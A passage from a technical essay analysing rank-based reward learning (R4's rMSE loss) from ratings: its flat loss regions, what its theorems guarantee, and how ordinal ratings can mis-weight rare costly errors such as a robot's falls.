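to the average loss, where $v_i$ is the variance of the predicted returns in class $i$. With three classes and ε = 1, the penalty is two ninths of the summed variances. Kharyal and colleagues list the preservation of differences within a class as an advantage of rMSE over RbRL. That advantage appears only after the classes have moved apart.

### Well-separated returns: the loss is flat

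Once neighbouring returns in a draw are at least ε apart, the soft ranks equal the true ranks. If the order is right, they also equal the class numbers, so the loss and its gradient are zero. Predicted returns of 0, 1 and 2 for "bad", "okay" and "good" then give the same loss as −40, 5 and 10. The loss no longer pulls classes towards even spacing or clips towards the average of their class. Unlike the logistic pairwise loss, it doesn't keep widening the gaps between returns.

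The gradient can also be zero when the order is wrong. If we multiply the earlier predictions by ten, the "okay" clip has a return of 0, the "bad" clip 5 and the "good" clip 10. Their soft ranks are exactly 0, 1 and 2, but their class numbers are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is 2/3. Each clip is alone in its pool, so a small change in any return leaves the soft ranks and the loss unchanged. The order is the same as before the scaling, but rMSE can no longer correct it.

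The next table compares the strength of the correction under three losses when the "good" clip lies far above the other two, with ε = 1 for rMSE and a margin of 1 for the hinge loss. The columns have different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

| "Okay" return minus "bad" return | rMSE | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.38 |
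| 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −0.9 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

When the two clips are in the right order, rMSE resembles a hinge loss with margin ε, since both stop correcting the pair once the gap reaches ε. When they are in the wrong order, the correction from rMSE grows with the gap until the gap reaches ε, and then disappears. The pairwise losses apply a full or nearly full correction to pairs misordered by more than ε, where rMSE applies none.

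Averaged over all eight draws, the six clips show the same pattern:

| Predicted returns (worst clip to best) | Order between classes | Average rMSE, ε = 1 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 (the hidden returns) | correct | 0 | zero |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | correct | 0 | zero |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | correct | 0 | zero |
| −4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1 (the hidden returns divided by ten) | correct | 0.17 | not zero |
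| 0, 0, 50, 76, 74, 100 | one pair wrong | 0.17 | zero |

The hidden returns, which did worst under RbRL, have zero loss here. The last two rows have the same loss to two decimal places. In the fourth row, the order is right but the gaps are too small, so training will widen them. In the last row, the gaps are wide, but one "okay" clip ranks above one "good" clip. Training on these ratings with rMSE alone will not correct that mistake.

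### What can keep training off the plateau?

In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) require that a smooth replacement for a function have no extended regions with zero derivative. The soft ranks in R4 don't meet this requirement when ε is small compared with the gaps. This matters in practice only if the reward model enters the flat region with the wrong order.

Small initial returns help, because then all the clips start in one pool and rMSE can sort them before it moves them apart. But returns add up over a whole clip, so keeping them small requires very small differences in reward per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on the rewards of a 50-step clip add up to 39.5. If an untrained network gives one clip an average of 0.025 more reward per step than another, their returns differ by 1. For 200-step clips, an average difference of 0.012 is enough.

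Clips of different lengths make this worse. Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on clips of up to 200 steps that ended early if the robot fell, so longer clips usually showed better behaviour. If an untrained network gives every step a reward of −0.05, a "bad" clip of 50 steps has a return of −1.98, an "okay" clip of 100 steps has −3.17 and a "good" clip of 200 steps has −4.33. The order is completely reversed, the loss is as high as it can be for three classes, and the gradient for this draw is zero. R4 still learned useful rewards from the Hopper ratings, so training usually gets past such a start somehow.

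Other draws may provide a gradient, since two clips that are far apart in one list may each be close to some other clip in another list. All the clips also share the same network, so correcting its output for one clip changes its outputs for the rest. In the Hopper example, a single draw with two clips of similar length could begin to change the reward that the network gives to every step.

Another is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the predicted rewards to the loss. Kharyal and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.01 for most of their online experiments (0.005 for a humanoid robot) and no penalty for their offline experiments. The penalty pulls all returns towards zero, even where rMSE is flat. In the example with returns of 0, 5 and 10, the penalty would have to shrink the returns to less than a fifth of their size before the gaps fell below 1 and rMSE could start to correct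 the order.

The same pull also acts on models whose order is already right. For three clips whose returns can move freely, rMSE plus 0.01 times the mean squared return is lowest at returns of about −0.99, 0 and 0.99. Given enough updates, the penalty would therefore replace any uneven spacing the model had learned with even spacing. As with the hinge loss, the spacing then comes from the penalty and not from the ratings.

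A larger ε makes the flat region smaller, but it also keeps more clips in the range where R4 acts as regression on class numbers. In the extreme case where an engineer squashes all returns into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps ε = 1, three different classes can never be far enough apart for the loss to reach zero, so the pull towards even spacing never ends. Blondel and colleagues found that squashing the values this way and tuning ε were important in an image classification task where only the position of the correct class mattered.

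When the reward network can freely scale its output, halving ε has the same effect as doubling all the returns. Changing ε then affects whether the untrained network starts on the slope or on the plateau, but not which orderings the model can learn. Kharyal and colleagues varied ε on a double-pendulum balancing task, and 83% of runs with values between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy. They don't report whether the other runs got stuck on the plateau or failed for another reason.

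Other soft ranks have no completely flat regions. *LapSum* (2025) counts the clips below a given clip by adding up smooth steps that have some slope at every distance. Each step is taken from the cumulative curve of a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak. For the returns 0, 5 and 10, with a width setting of 1, the squared error on these ranks pushes the misplaced "okay" clip upwards with a strength of 0.0045. If the "okay" and "bad" clips were tied, the strength would be 0.33. The push is in the right direction in both cases, but at a strength of 0.0045 the correction could take a very long time.

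R4 could use such alternatives because it only sorts lists with one item per class. The main advantage of Blondel's method is speed on long lists, where methods that compare all pairs run out of memory at a few thousand items. However, in Blondel's image classification experiments, the projection method did slightly better than ordinary cross-entropy, while the smooth all-pairs count did no better, even though its gradient never vanishes.

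Another option would be straight-through estimation, which computes the loss with the true function and uses a smooth replacement only for the derivatives. Paulus and colleagues support it throughout their software. With true ranks in the loss and a large ε in the derivatives, R4 would have a gradient for the returns 0, 5 and 10. Once the order was right, every rank error would be exactly zero, so the push towards even spacing would also stop. This follows from the formulas, but Kharyal and colleagues don't test it.

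### What the theorems prove

The theory behind R4 describes which reward functions minimise rMSE. Kharyal and colleagues make four assumptions:

- A fixed reward function, $r^*$, determines the true return of each clip.
- The rater cuts the range of true returns into classes and always assigns a clip to the class that contains its return.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent $r^*$.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

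Proposition 1 states that $r^*$ always minimises rMSE but doesn't always minimise the RbRL loss. Under the assumptions, $r^*$ orders the clips in every draw by class, so each clip's rank equals its class number and rMSE is zero, its lowest possible value. The six clips discussed earlier are a case where $r^*$ doesn't minimise the RbRL loss.

By Theorem 1, a reward function minimises rMSE if and only if it orders the classes correctly, meaning that any clip with a higher rating also has a higher predicted return. The argument for $r^*$ also proves that correct ordering is sufficient, because it relies only on $r^*$ ordering the classes correctly. To prove that correct ordering is necessary, suppose the loss is zero on every draw. Any two clips with different ratings appear together in some draw, and zero loss on that draw means that their ranks match their classes, so the better-rated clip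 has the higher predicted return.

Kharyal and colleagues describe the set of minimisers as complete and minimal. In their summary for general readers, they say that the method neither misses a valid solution nor includes an invalid one. "Valid" here means only that a solution is consistent with the order of the ratings, so even a model that ranks the broken robot above the idle one can qualify. Theorem 1 therefore shows that rMSE with exact ranks leaves the spacing between classes and the differences within them undetermined, and gives no reason to expect the learned spacing to be right.

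The paper correctly adds that no other objective could narrow this set further without new assumptions. This is why threshold models and regression on class numbers need extra assumptions to determine the spacing.

Such a guarantee doesn't require ranks, either. A pairwise 0–1 loss counts the pairs of clips from different classes whose predicted returns are tied or in the wrong order, and it is zero for exactly the same reward functions. So Theorem 1 distinguishes rMSE from RbRL, but not from a method based on pairs. Like true ranks, this 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, which is a weakness in practice.

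With a fixed ε above zero, the loss is zero only if clips from different classes are at least ε apart, which is also when a hinge loss with margin ε is zero. The hidden returns divided by ten don't meet this condition, even though they order the classes correctly and would lead an agent to the same policy as the hidden returns. The margin requirement does no harm if the reward model can multiply its output by a constant, because it can then scale up any correctly ordered outputs until the gaps are large enough.

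### Approximate ranks

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption of exact ranks. It allows each soft rank to differ from the true rank by at most δ, provided that

$$\delta < \frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2}$$

for $n$ classes, with $n$ greater than 2. The theorem states that the reward functions with an rMSE of at most δ² are then exactly those that order the classes correctly.

The proof compares the highest possible loss for a correct order with the lowest possible loss for an incorrect one. If the order is correct, every error is at most δ, so the loss (the mean squared error) is at most δ². If it is incorrect, at least two clips have a true rank that differs from their class number by 1 or more. Each soft rank is within δ of the true rank, so these clips each have an error of at least 1 − δ, and the loss is at least $2(1-\delta)^2/n$. The condition on δ ensures that this lower bound is greater than δ².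 The condition allows δ to be up to 0.45 for three classes, 0.37 for six and 0.31 for ten, so a longer scale requires more accurate soft ranks.

No fixed ε above zero satisfies this condition for every reward model. If three returns are equal, each has a soft rank of 1, which is one position away from the true rank of at least one clip, however the tie is broken. If returns for three classes are evenly spaced, their soft ranks are within 0.45 of the true ranks only when the gaps are at least 0.55 times ε. The theorem often doesn't apply early in training, when returns are close together.

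The proof also considers one draw at a time, while training averages the loss over many draws, and the paper doesn't discuss how this affects the guarantee. In the table of six clips, the model with one wrong pair has exact soft ranks, so any δ below 0.45 is a valid bound. With δ = 0.44, the threshold is 0.19. The model's average loss is 0.17, which is below the threshold even though the order is wrong. The mistake appears in only two of the eight draws, where the loss is 0.67. The guarantee holds if the loss is below the threshold in every draw, but a low average doesn't prove that the order is right. With hundreds of clips in each class, one wrong pair would barely affect the average. Theorem 1 doesn't have this problem, because the average is zero only if the loss is zero in every draw.

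Both theorems cover only the clips in the dataset, not those the agent will produce later, and both assume the rater never makes a mistake. If a rater calls one clip "okay" and another with the same return "good", no reward function based on the true returns can satisfy both ratings. Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy ratings separately.

The theorems also don't show that training will find a minimiser. To support the assumption of exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues print the soft ranks of lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100, with ε = 0.065. The ranks are exact whenever no two numbers are closer than 0.065, which is true of about 94% of such lists. But the gradient is zero under the same condition. As ε shrinks, the loss satisfies the theorem's assumption for more reward models, but its gradient is also zero for more of them, so gradient descent can't improve them.

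Kharyal and colleagues point out that only the optimiser needs differentiable ranks. A method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss could use true ranks directly, and could cross a plateau if some changes were large enough. Such methods are usually too slow for large networks, but the smallest reward model in the R4 experiments has a single hidden layer of ten units.

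## When does losing the size of an error change the chosen policy?

A reward model can get every distance between classes wrong and still lead the agent to the best policy. If the robot always starts in the same position and each action always has the same result, a policy without random choices produces exactly one trajectory, and the best such policy is the one whose trajectory has the highest return. Choosing at random between trajectories can't do better, because it gives an average of their returns. Any reward model that ranks all trajectories in the right order therefore identifies the best policy, whether it subtracts 1 point or 1,000 for a fall. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) also note in *ResponseRank* that in deterministic tasks the best policy depends only on the order of the returns.

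Ratings give a little less than this, because they don't rank trajectories within the top class. The robot that walks well and the one that walks very well are both "good", so a reward model that orders the classes correctly might score either one higher. The agent can lose at most the spread of true returns inside the top class, which is 2 points here. If the rater had only two classes and called everything from "walks poorly" upwards "good", the agent could lose 6. The order also has to be right for trajectories that nobody has rated, because the agent will pursue whichever one the model scores highest.

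### A gamble between "good" and "bad"

Losing the size of an error can change the chosen policy when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose policy A always produces the clip worth 5, which the rater calls "okay". Policy B produces the clip worth 10 with probability 0.6 and the fall worth −40 with probability 0.4. The next table compares their expected returns, computed from the hidden returns and from two reward models that give every clip in a class the same return.

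| Returns used | Policy A | Policy B | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden returns | 5 | −10 | A |
| Bad 0, okay 1, good 2 | 1 | 1.2 | B |
| Bad −10, okay 1, good 2 | 1 | −2.8 | A |

Both reward models order the classes correctly and have an rMSE of zero (with ε = 1), so R4's loss does not distinguish between them. Yet an agent trained on the first loses 15 points of true return.

To see what decides the choice, let $d_1$ be the gap between "bad" and "okay" and $d_2$ the gap between "okay" and "good". The expected return of a policy is then the return of "bad", plus $d_1$ times the probability of "okay" or better, plus $d_2$ times the probability of "good". Policy A is always at least "okay" and never "good", while both probabilities are 0.6 for policy B. Subtracting gives

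$$\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[B] = 0.4\,d_1 - 0.6\,d_2$$

The agent therefore chooses B whenever the lower gap is less than 1.5 times the upper one. If B falls with probability $p$ instead of 0.4, the critical ratio is $(1-p)/p$. (This calculation and the others on the robot in this section are derived here, not taken from a paper.)

| Source of the returns | Lower gap ÷ upper gap | Agent chooses B if the risk of falling is below |
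|---|---|---|
| RbRL with three classes and a large $k$; regression on class numbers | 1 | 50% |
| Logarithmic targets with 50 steps | 4.8 | 17% |
| Hidden returns of these three clips | 9 | 10% |
| Class returns −10, 1 and 2 | 11 | 8% |

With even spacing, the agent makes the wrong choice for any risk between 10% and 50%, and near 50% it loses 20 points by doing so. The model in the last row is wrong only between 8% and 10%, where it is slightly too cautious and loses less than 1 point. A mistake in the spacing changes the choice only if the risk of some available gamble lies between the true threshold and the learned one. A reward model can therefore work well on a dry floor, where falls are very rare, and fail on a slippery one.

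Some comparisons between policies don't depend on the spacing. If one policy is at least as likely as another to reach "okay" or better, and at least as likely to reach "good", its expected class return is at least as high for any spacing. For example, a version of B that turned half its falls into poor walking would beat B under any spacing. With only two classes there is a single gap, so every correctly ordered pair of class returns leads to the same policy, the one most likely to produce a "good" clip.

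These results treat each class as having one value. If B risked standing still instead of falling, the outcome would still be "bad", but B would be the better policy, with an expected return of 6.8.

### Can an agent avoid using distances?

An agent could use a criterion other than the expected return. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes a version of the Markov decision process, proposed by Weng in 2011, in which rewards have an order but no size. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) presents a learning algorithm for such rewards. Zap and colleagues object to numerical rewards because enough cured patients can offset a death when rewards are averaged. Their agent instead estimates how often each action leads to each class of reward, then picks the action most likely to get a better class than a randomly chosen alternative, with ties counting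 half.

In the robot example, B gets a better result than A 60% of the time, so this rule chooses B however bad the fall is. In the medical example, it would choose a treatment that cures 60% of patients and kills the rest over one that keeps every patient alive but uncured. Zap and colleagues point out that an agent could instead avoid the lowest class completely. That rule rejects B when the risk of falling is 40%, but it would also reject B if the risk were one in a million. Both rules trade off "good" against "bad" without any information about how much the person cares.

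### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about which comparisons contain this information. The table summarises their theorems for complete trajectories in a known environment. It leaves out anything that even exact returns can't determine.

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the returns |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with logistic noise of known strength | A constant added to every return |
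| Choices between gambles over trajectories | A constant added to every return, and the scale |
| Error-free comparisons | At least the constant and the scale, and in some environments the relative sizes of the gaps |

Adding the same constant to every complete trajectory's return, or multiplying all returns by a positive number, doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. The first two kinds of data are therefore enough to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues make an exception for error-free comparisons because ordinal information is "insufficient in stochastic environments". Their theorem for complete trajectories gives only a lower bound on how much these comparisons leave undetermined, and the exact amount is still unknown.

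Error-free ratings have the same weakness, since a threshold model can learn the gaps only from raters' confusions.

Choices between gambles measure the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which is the information the robot needs. An engineer could ask the rater to choose between certain "okay" walking and a gamble between very good walking and a fall, and vary the risk of the fall. A rater whose preferences match the hidden returns would switch at a 10% risk, which implies that the gap between a fall and okay walking is nine times the gap between okay and very good walking. This inference relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, so the rater has to weigh probabilities consistently, and small probabilities may be hard to judge.

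### The argument for asking about amounts

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that language models need cardinal feedback, which indicates how much better one response is than another. Their theorem states that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of responses can select the developer's favorite model for every possible combination of developer preferences and available models.

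The proof needs two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better response to a different prompt. Two developers could agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical comparisons, so the algorithm would select the same model for both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

The models respond deterministically. The conflict arises because the developer can't have the better response to both prompts. If every combination of responses were available, the developer could choose the best response to each prompt, and knowing the order of the responses would again be enough. In practice, fine-tuning keeps a model close to its starting point, and improving some responses can make others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during ordinary direct preference optimization, 27% ended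 with a higher loss than at the start.

The same problem arises when one robot policy has to work in several places. Policy B might walk very well on flat floors but fall whenever it starts on stairs. If 40% of episodes start on stairs, its expected return is the same −10, even though the starting surface completely determines whether it falls.

The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every possible preference. It doesn't establish how often ordinal data lead to a bad choice, and it doesn't cover raters whose errors depend on the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum argue separately against relying on such errors. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two preferences look equally strong in the data. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they provide no direct estimate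 of how often people would disagree.

They propose instead asking how much money a person would pay to get the better response. Unlike steps on a rating scale, amounts of money have meaningful ratios, so an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1. They then train the reward model to match the stated amounts using squared error. They prove that, with enough data to cover every prompt and response, this method always selects the preferred model, provided that the answers are accurate and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

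Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across labelers. On a small shared set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. They reported that stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary direct preference optimization. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for direct preference optimization. This supports the argument that amounts help with trade-offs, though ordinal data were usually good enough.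 This test may overstate the benefit, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising.

In full training runs on the human data, training with the stated amounts and training without them chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by its stated amount gave 56.7% and 52.8%. The weighted advantage varied from 4 to 28 points with the strength of regularization, so its size is very uncertain. Training without amounts did better on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, which measures wins against GPT-4, using amounts raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%, but both models lost nearly all their comparisons.

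Numerical judgments can also be less reliable than comparisons. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), people either scored items or compared them. Orderings derived from the scores usually contained more errors than direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers saw two responses and stated an amount for the difference between them, which may be easier than scoring one item alone.

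Kaufmann and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from signals such as how quickly a person answered, rather than asking for a number. They use only the order of those signals within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. Their reward model learns that a quick choice implies a larger difference than a slow one. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. Ranking the differences between clips gives more information than ranking the clips themselves and can, under suitable assumptions, determine the returns up to a constant and a scale. But if people answer equally fast about a spelling mistake and a dangerous error, response times don't show which is worse, a weakness they share with choice frequencies.

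### Measuring a fall in hops

For robots, the order of clips can contain some information about the size of rewards. A clip's return is the sum of its rewards, so the order of several returns can limit the size of the rewards within them.

Skalse and colleagues give an example in which order alone fixes a ratio exactly. An agent in a single state can take an action worth 1 or an action worth $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice has a return of $1+\gamma$, the same as taking the second once. If the rater reports this tie, the second action must be worth $1+\gamma$ times the first. The opposite happens if each episode contains only one rewarded step. No clip then combines two rewards, and any values in the right order fit the data. (The paper's own example of this opposite case has only one non-zero reward, so changing it merely changes the scale.)

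Ratings usually give inequalities instead of exact ratios. Suppose each hop of a one-legged robot is worth $h$, a fall costs $f$ and standing still is worth 0. If the rater puts "ten hops, then a fall" in a lower class than "stands still", then, without discounting,

$$10h - f < 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f > 10h$$

The penalty for a fall is larger than the reward for ten hops. If the rater also ranks "thirty hops, then a fall" above "stands still", the penalty is smaller than the reward for thirty hops. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per hop, the first bound becomes 10.6 hops, because the fall comes after the hops and is discounted more.

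These bounds apply without a new loss. The reward model adds up the same per-step rewards in every clip, so any model that orders the three clips correctly must satisfy both inequalities. Earlier calculations left out this constraint by letting the model score each clip independently. The constraint also narrows the set of reward functions with zero rMSE.

Regression on class numbers would turn the bound into a fixed value. Suppose the data contain only "stands still" and "ten hops, then a fall", both rated "bad" (0), and "ten hops", rated "good" (2). To predict these numbers exactly, the model must give each hop a reward of 0.2 and the fall a reward of −2. The fall then cancels out exactly ten hops, even if the rater thinks it should cancel out forty.

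A rough bound can be enough to choose the right policy. Let a hop be worth 1 point, so that A produces five hops and B produces either ten hops or an immediate fall. A is better if

$$f > \frac{5-10p}{p}$$

| Probability that B falls | A is better if a fall costs more than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 hops |
| 20% | 15 hops |
| 11% | 35.5 hops |
| 1% | 490 hops |

At a 40% risk, rating "three hops, then a fall" below "stands still" would settle the choice. At a 1% risk, showing that A is better would take a clip with 490 hops before the fall. The bounds are therefore least practical for rare disasters, where the agent's reward function must reflect that an error is extremely bad.

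### Which clips have to be rated?

A clip's rating helps measure the size of an error when the clip also contains enough good behaviour to compare it with. Clips of only a fall or only hops show that falling is bad and hopping is good, but not how their sizes compare. Varying the number of hops in a clip with a fall until the rating changes gives an upper and a lower bound on the fall's penalty relative to the reward for a hop.

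The two clips being compared also need different ratings. In the six-clip example, "stands still" is already in the lowest class, so the rater can't put anything below it, but a clip from a higher class can serve as the reference instead. If "four hops" is "okay" and "seven hops, then a fall" is "bad", then $7h - f < 4h$, so a fall subtracts more reward than three hops add. This is just enough to reject B at a 40% risk.

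The method assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of what happens in it. If a rater calls every clip with a fall "bad", however many hops come first, the lower bound grows with the length of the longest clip shown, and there is no upper bound. The reward model also has to value the hops in the mixed clip as much as other hops. If the robot visibly wobbles before it falls, a flexible network could give the wobbly hops a low reward and the fall a smaller penalty.

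Language-model ratings usually don't allow such bounds, because the reward model gives one number to a whole response and raters judge each prompt separately. Comparisons of several responses at once would involve sums of rewards again, as do the overall choices between models in Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt experiment.

Even for a robot, the rater may never see the useful clips. In their online experiments, Kharyal and colleagues choose clips from the 50 most recent trajectories, some with high predicted returns and the rest with lower ones. They take a fixed-length segment from each trajectory, with equal odds of using a random segment or the one with the highest predicted return. Once the reward model predicts low rewards for falls, the highest-scoring segment of "ten hops, then a fall" will tend to leave out the fall.

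Random segments can also miss a fall. Suppose a 200-step episode ends when the robot falls, and the rater sees segments of 50 steps. Only one of the 151 possible segments contains the last step. Since half of the segments are random, the rater sees the fall in about one of every 300 queries from such episodes. If the policy falls in 1% of episodes, there is a 61% chance that none of the latest 50 trajectories contains a fall. Early in training the robot may fall before it can hop, and later it may hop without falling, so the informative mixture of hopping and falling could be common only for a short time.

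Kharyal and colleagues change their rating scale during training, which could remove a bound the rater has already supplied. Early on, they use finer classes for poor behaviour, which might separate "ten hops, then a fall" from "stands still". As better trajectories appear, they merge these classes into a single "low quality" class. The two clips then have the same rating, and the loss no longer requires the penalty for a fall to exceed the reward for ten hops.

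Choosing clips that several reward models score differently would help, since models with different penalties for falling give very different scores to clips that mix hops and falls. But this method can select only from behaviour the agent has already produced. In a simulator, an engineer could create the missing clips by letting the robot hop a chosen number of times and then making it fall.

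## What happens to different errors that get the same rating?

A reward model can have the right distance between its classes and still treat two different errors as equal. Suppose policy C stands still half the time and produces the "okay" clip worth 5 the other half. Policy D produces the same "okay" clip half the time but falls and breaks the other half. Their true expected returns are 3.5 and −17.5. A reward model that assigns 0 to every "bad" clip and 1 to every "okay" clip gives both policies an expected return of 0.5, so training on it gives the agent no incentive to avoid D.

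Widening the gap below "okay" corrected the choice in the gamble between policies A and B, but it doesn't help here, because lowering the value of "bad" from 0 to −10 gives both policies a value of −4.5.

The problem gets worse if the probabilities differ. Suppose C stands still with probability $p$, D falls with probability $q$, and both produce the "okay" clip the rest of the time. With one value per class, the agent prefers D whenever $q < p$. Compared with the "okay" clip, a fall loses 45 points and standing still loses 3, so D is really better only when $q < p/15$. The agent would therefore choose a policy that falls 49% of the time over one that stands still 50% of the time, although anything above a 3.3% risk of falling is too much. (The calculations on the robot in this section are derived here, not taken from a paper.)

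### Degree and kind

Both robots in the "good" clips walk, but one walks better. Falling and standing still differ in kind as well as degree, because they have different causes, do different damage and need different fixes.

A longer scale can separate the two "bad" clips by degree. Kharyal and colleagues let raters in their user study extend the scale downwards, so someone who had given the idle robot a 0 could give the broken one a −1. But the −1 doesn't show that the robot fell. If another robot damages the furniture and also gets a −1, two different errors again share a class.

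Errors can differ in kind even when their returns are about the same. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tennis player who misses the ball completely or hits it out of bounds. Both lose the point, but the miss is the more serious mistake for someone learning to play. An agent that only maximises a fixed expected return loses nothing by treating two errors alike if they lower the return equally. The kind of error matters when those effects on the return change, for example when the robot moves to a room with a stone floor. The old ratings don't show which of the "bad" clips should now score lower, so someone has to watch them again.

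### Allowing a difference without teaching it

None of the losses can directly teach the model which of two "bad" clips is worse, because swapping the clips' predicted returns leaves every loss unchanged. RbRL and regression on class numbers also pull the two predicted returns together, whereas strict pairs and rMSE (once the classes are far enough apart) largely leave them unchanged.

Whether the fall ends up below standing still then depends on how the reward model generalises. A very small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose it receives only two facts about each clip, the distance walked in metres and whether the robot fell (1 or 0), and predicts

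$$\hat G = a \cdot \text{metres} + b \cdot \text{fall}$$

Suppose the six robots walk 0, 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8 metres. Then $a = 1$ and $b = -42$ reproduce the hidden returns, apart from a constant of 2, so a fall cancels the reward for 42 metres of walking. But the model puts the classes in the right order as long as $a > 0$ and $b < 2a$. It could even give a fall the same reward as 1.9 metres of walking.

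| Loss | Cost of a fall learned from the ratings | If the model starts with the true cost of 42 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on class numbers | 0 metres | drops to 0 |
| RbRL, $k = 30$ | about 0.75 metres | drops to about 0.75 |
| Logistic loss on pairs | never more than 0.25 metres | shrinks slowly as $a$ grows |
| rMSE, ε = 1 | about 0.12 metres | stays at 42 |

For regression and RbRL, the middle column gives the cost that minimizes the loss. For the other two, it gives the result of small gradient steps from $a = b = 0$.

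With rMSE, the weight on distance at first grows 14 times as fast as the penalty for falling, because the "good" clips cover many metres and only one clip contains a fall. Distance alone soon separates the classes by ε, so the loss reaches zero and training stops. At that point, the penalty for a fall equals the reward for 12 centimetres of distance. An agent using this model would choose C over D, but it would still choose a 48% risk of falling over a 50% chance of standing still.

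Even that small penalty depends on the arbitrary number the engineer uses to record a fall. If that number is 10 instead of 1, the same ratings and loss lead to a penalty of about 1.5 metres, because the larger input makes the penalty grow faster.

Kharyal and colleagues list "preserving within-class diversity" as an advantage of rMSE over RbRL. The right-hand column supports "preserving", at least without the L2 penalty they use online, which would gradually shrink the cost. The middle column shows why the phrase can mislead. If the model hasn't learned elsewhere that falls are terrible, there is little diversity to preserve, and in this example RbRL ends with a higher cost for falling than rMSE does. "Allowing within-class diversity" would be more accurate.

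A real network receives far more than two inputs and may generalise better. The R4 experiments don't show whether it does, because their Trajectory Alignment Coefficients cover all trajectories encountered in training and so mix pairs from different classes with pairs from the same class. Computing the coefficient within each class would test this directly.

There is some evidence from language models that reward models do worse when the options are similar in overall quality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human annotations of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched the human ratings less closely when answers were similar in overall quality but appealed to different people. However, this disagreement makes the answers harder for any model to score, so poor generalisation may be only part of the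 explanation.

### Comparing clips within a class

White and colleagues suggest refining ratings with comparisons but haven't tested this. In the robot example, a single comparison between the fall and standing still would break the tie between C and D, since any lower value for the fall makes C better.

Comparing two errors in the same class wouldn't determine how much lower the value of the worse one should be. If the loss on that pair requires a margin of 1, a fall is equivalent to losing 2 metres in the small model trained with rMSE. The agent would then accept up to a 30% risk of falling to avoid a 50% chance of standing still. Finding the right distances therefore also requires gambles or clips that mix good and bad behaviour.

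Comparisons also take time. Putting 80 "bad" clips in complete order requires at least 395 comparisons in the worst case, even if the rater makes no mistakes. White's participants made 8.7 comparisons per minute, so this would take about 45 minutes, while rating the 80 clips would take under six. It's more practical to compare a few examples of each kind of error, but then the network has to recognise the same error in other clips.

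The closest test comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a language-model reward model on helpfulness ratings and then on graded comparisons. On the part of RewardBench that tests whether models can tell great answers from good ones, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.7%. Training on the comparisons improved the overall score only when the loss gave strong preferences more weight. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, it fell from 93.0 to 92.7. Many of the compared pairs had different ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from pairs with the same rating.

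For some errors, there may be no shared ranking to learn. Jiang's annotators often disagreed about which of two answers was better, and in those cases a single comparison mostly reflects one person's taste.

A rater can also explain a choice, which would identify the kind of error directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds such reasons to comparisons between trajectories. Wang's group also had annotators write justifications, and trained one model to produce a justification before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained only to name the better answer. They caution that the data covered fewer than 7,000 comparisons and that the justifications were free-form. Having annotators tick errors on a short list might work better.

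### Rating each attribute separately

Raters could instead give each robot clip two ratings, one for walking and one for damage. The broken robot and the idle one would both get "bad" for walking, but only the broken one would get "severe" for damage. A separate reward model can learn each scale, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of the two models' outputs.

Suppose "bad" and "okay" walking count as 0 and 1, and severe damage subtracts $w$. When $q < p/(1+w)$, the agent prefers the policy that falls. Any positive $w$ breaks the tie between C and D, and $w = 14$ gives the true limit of $p/15$. The ratings don't provide this value, so the engineer still has to decide how bad a fall is. But $w$ is a single visible number, and the engineer can raise it for the room with the stone floor without collecting new ratings.

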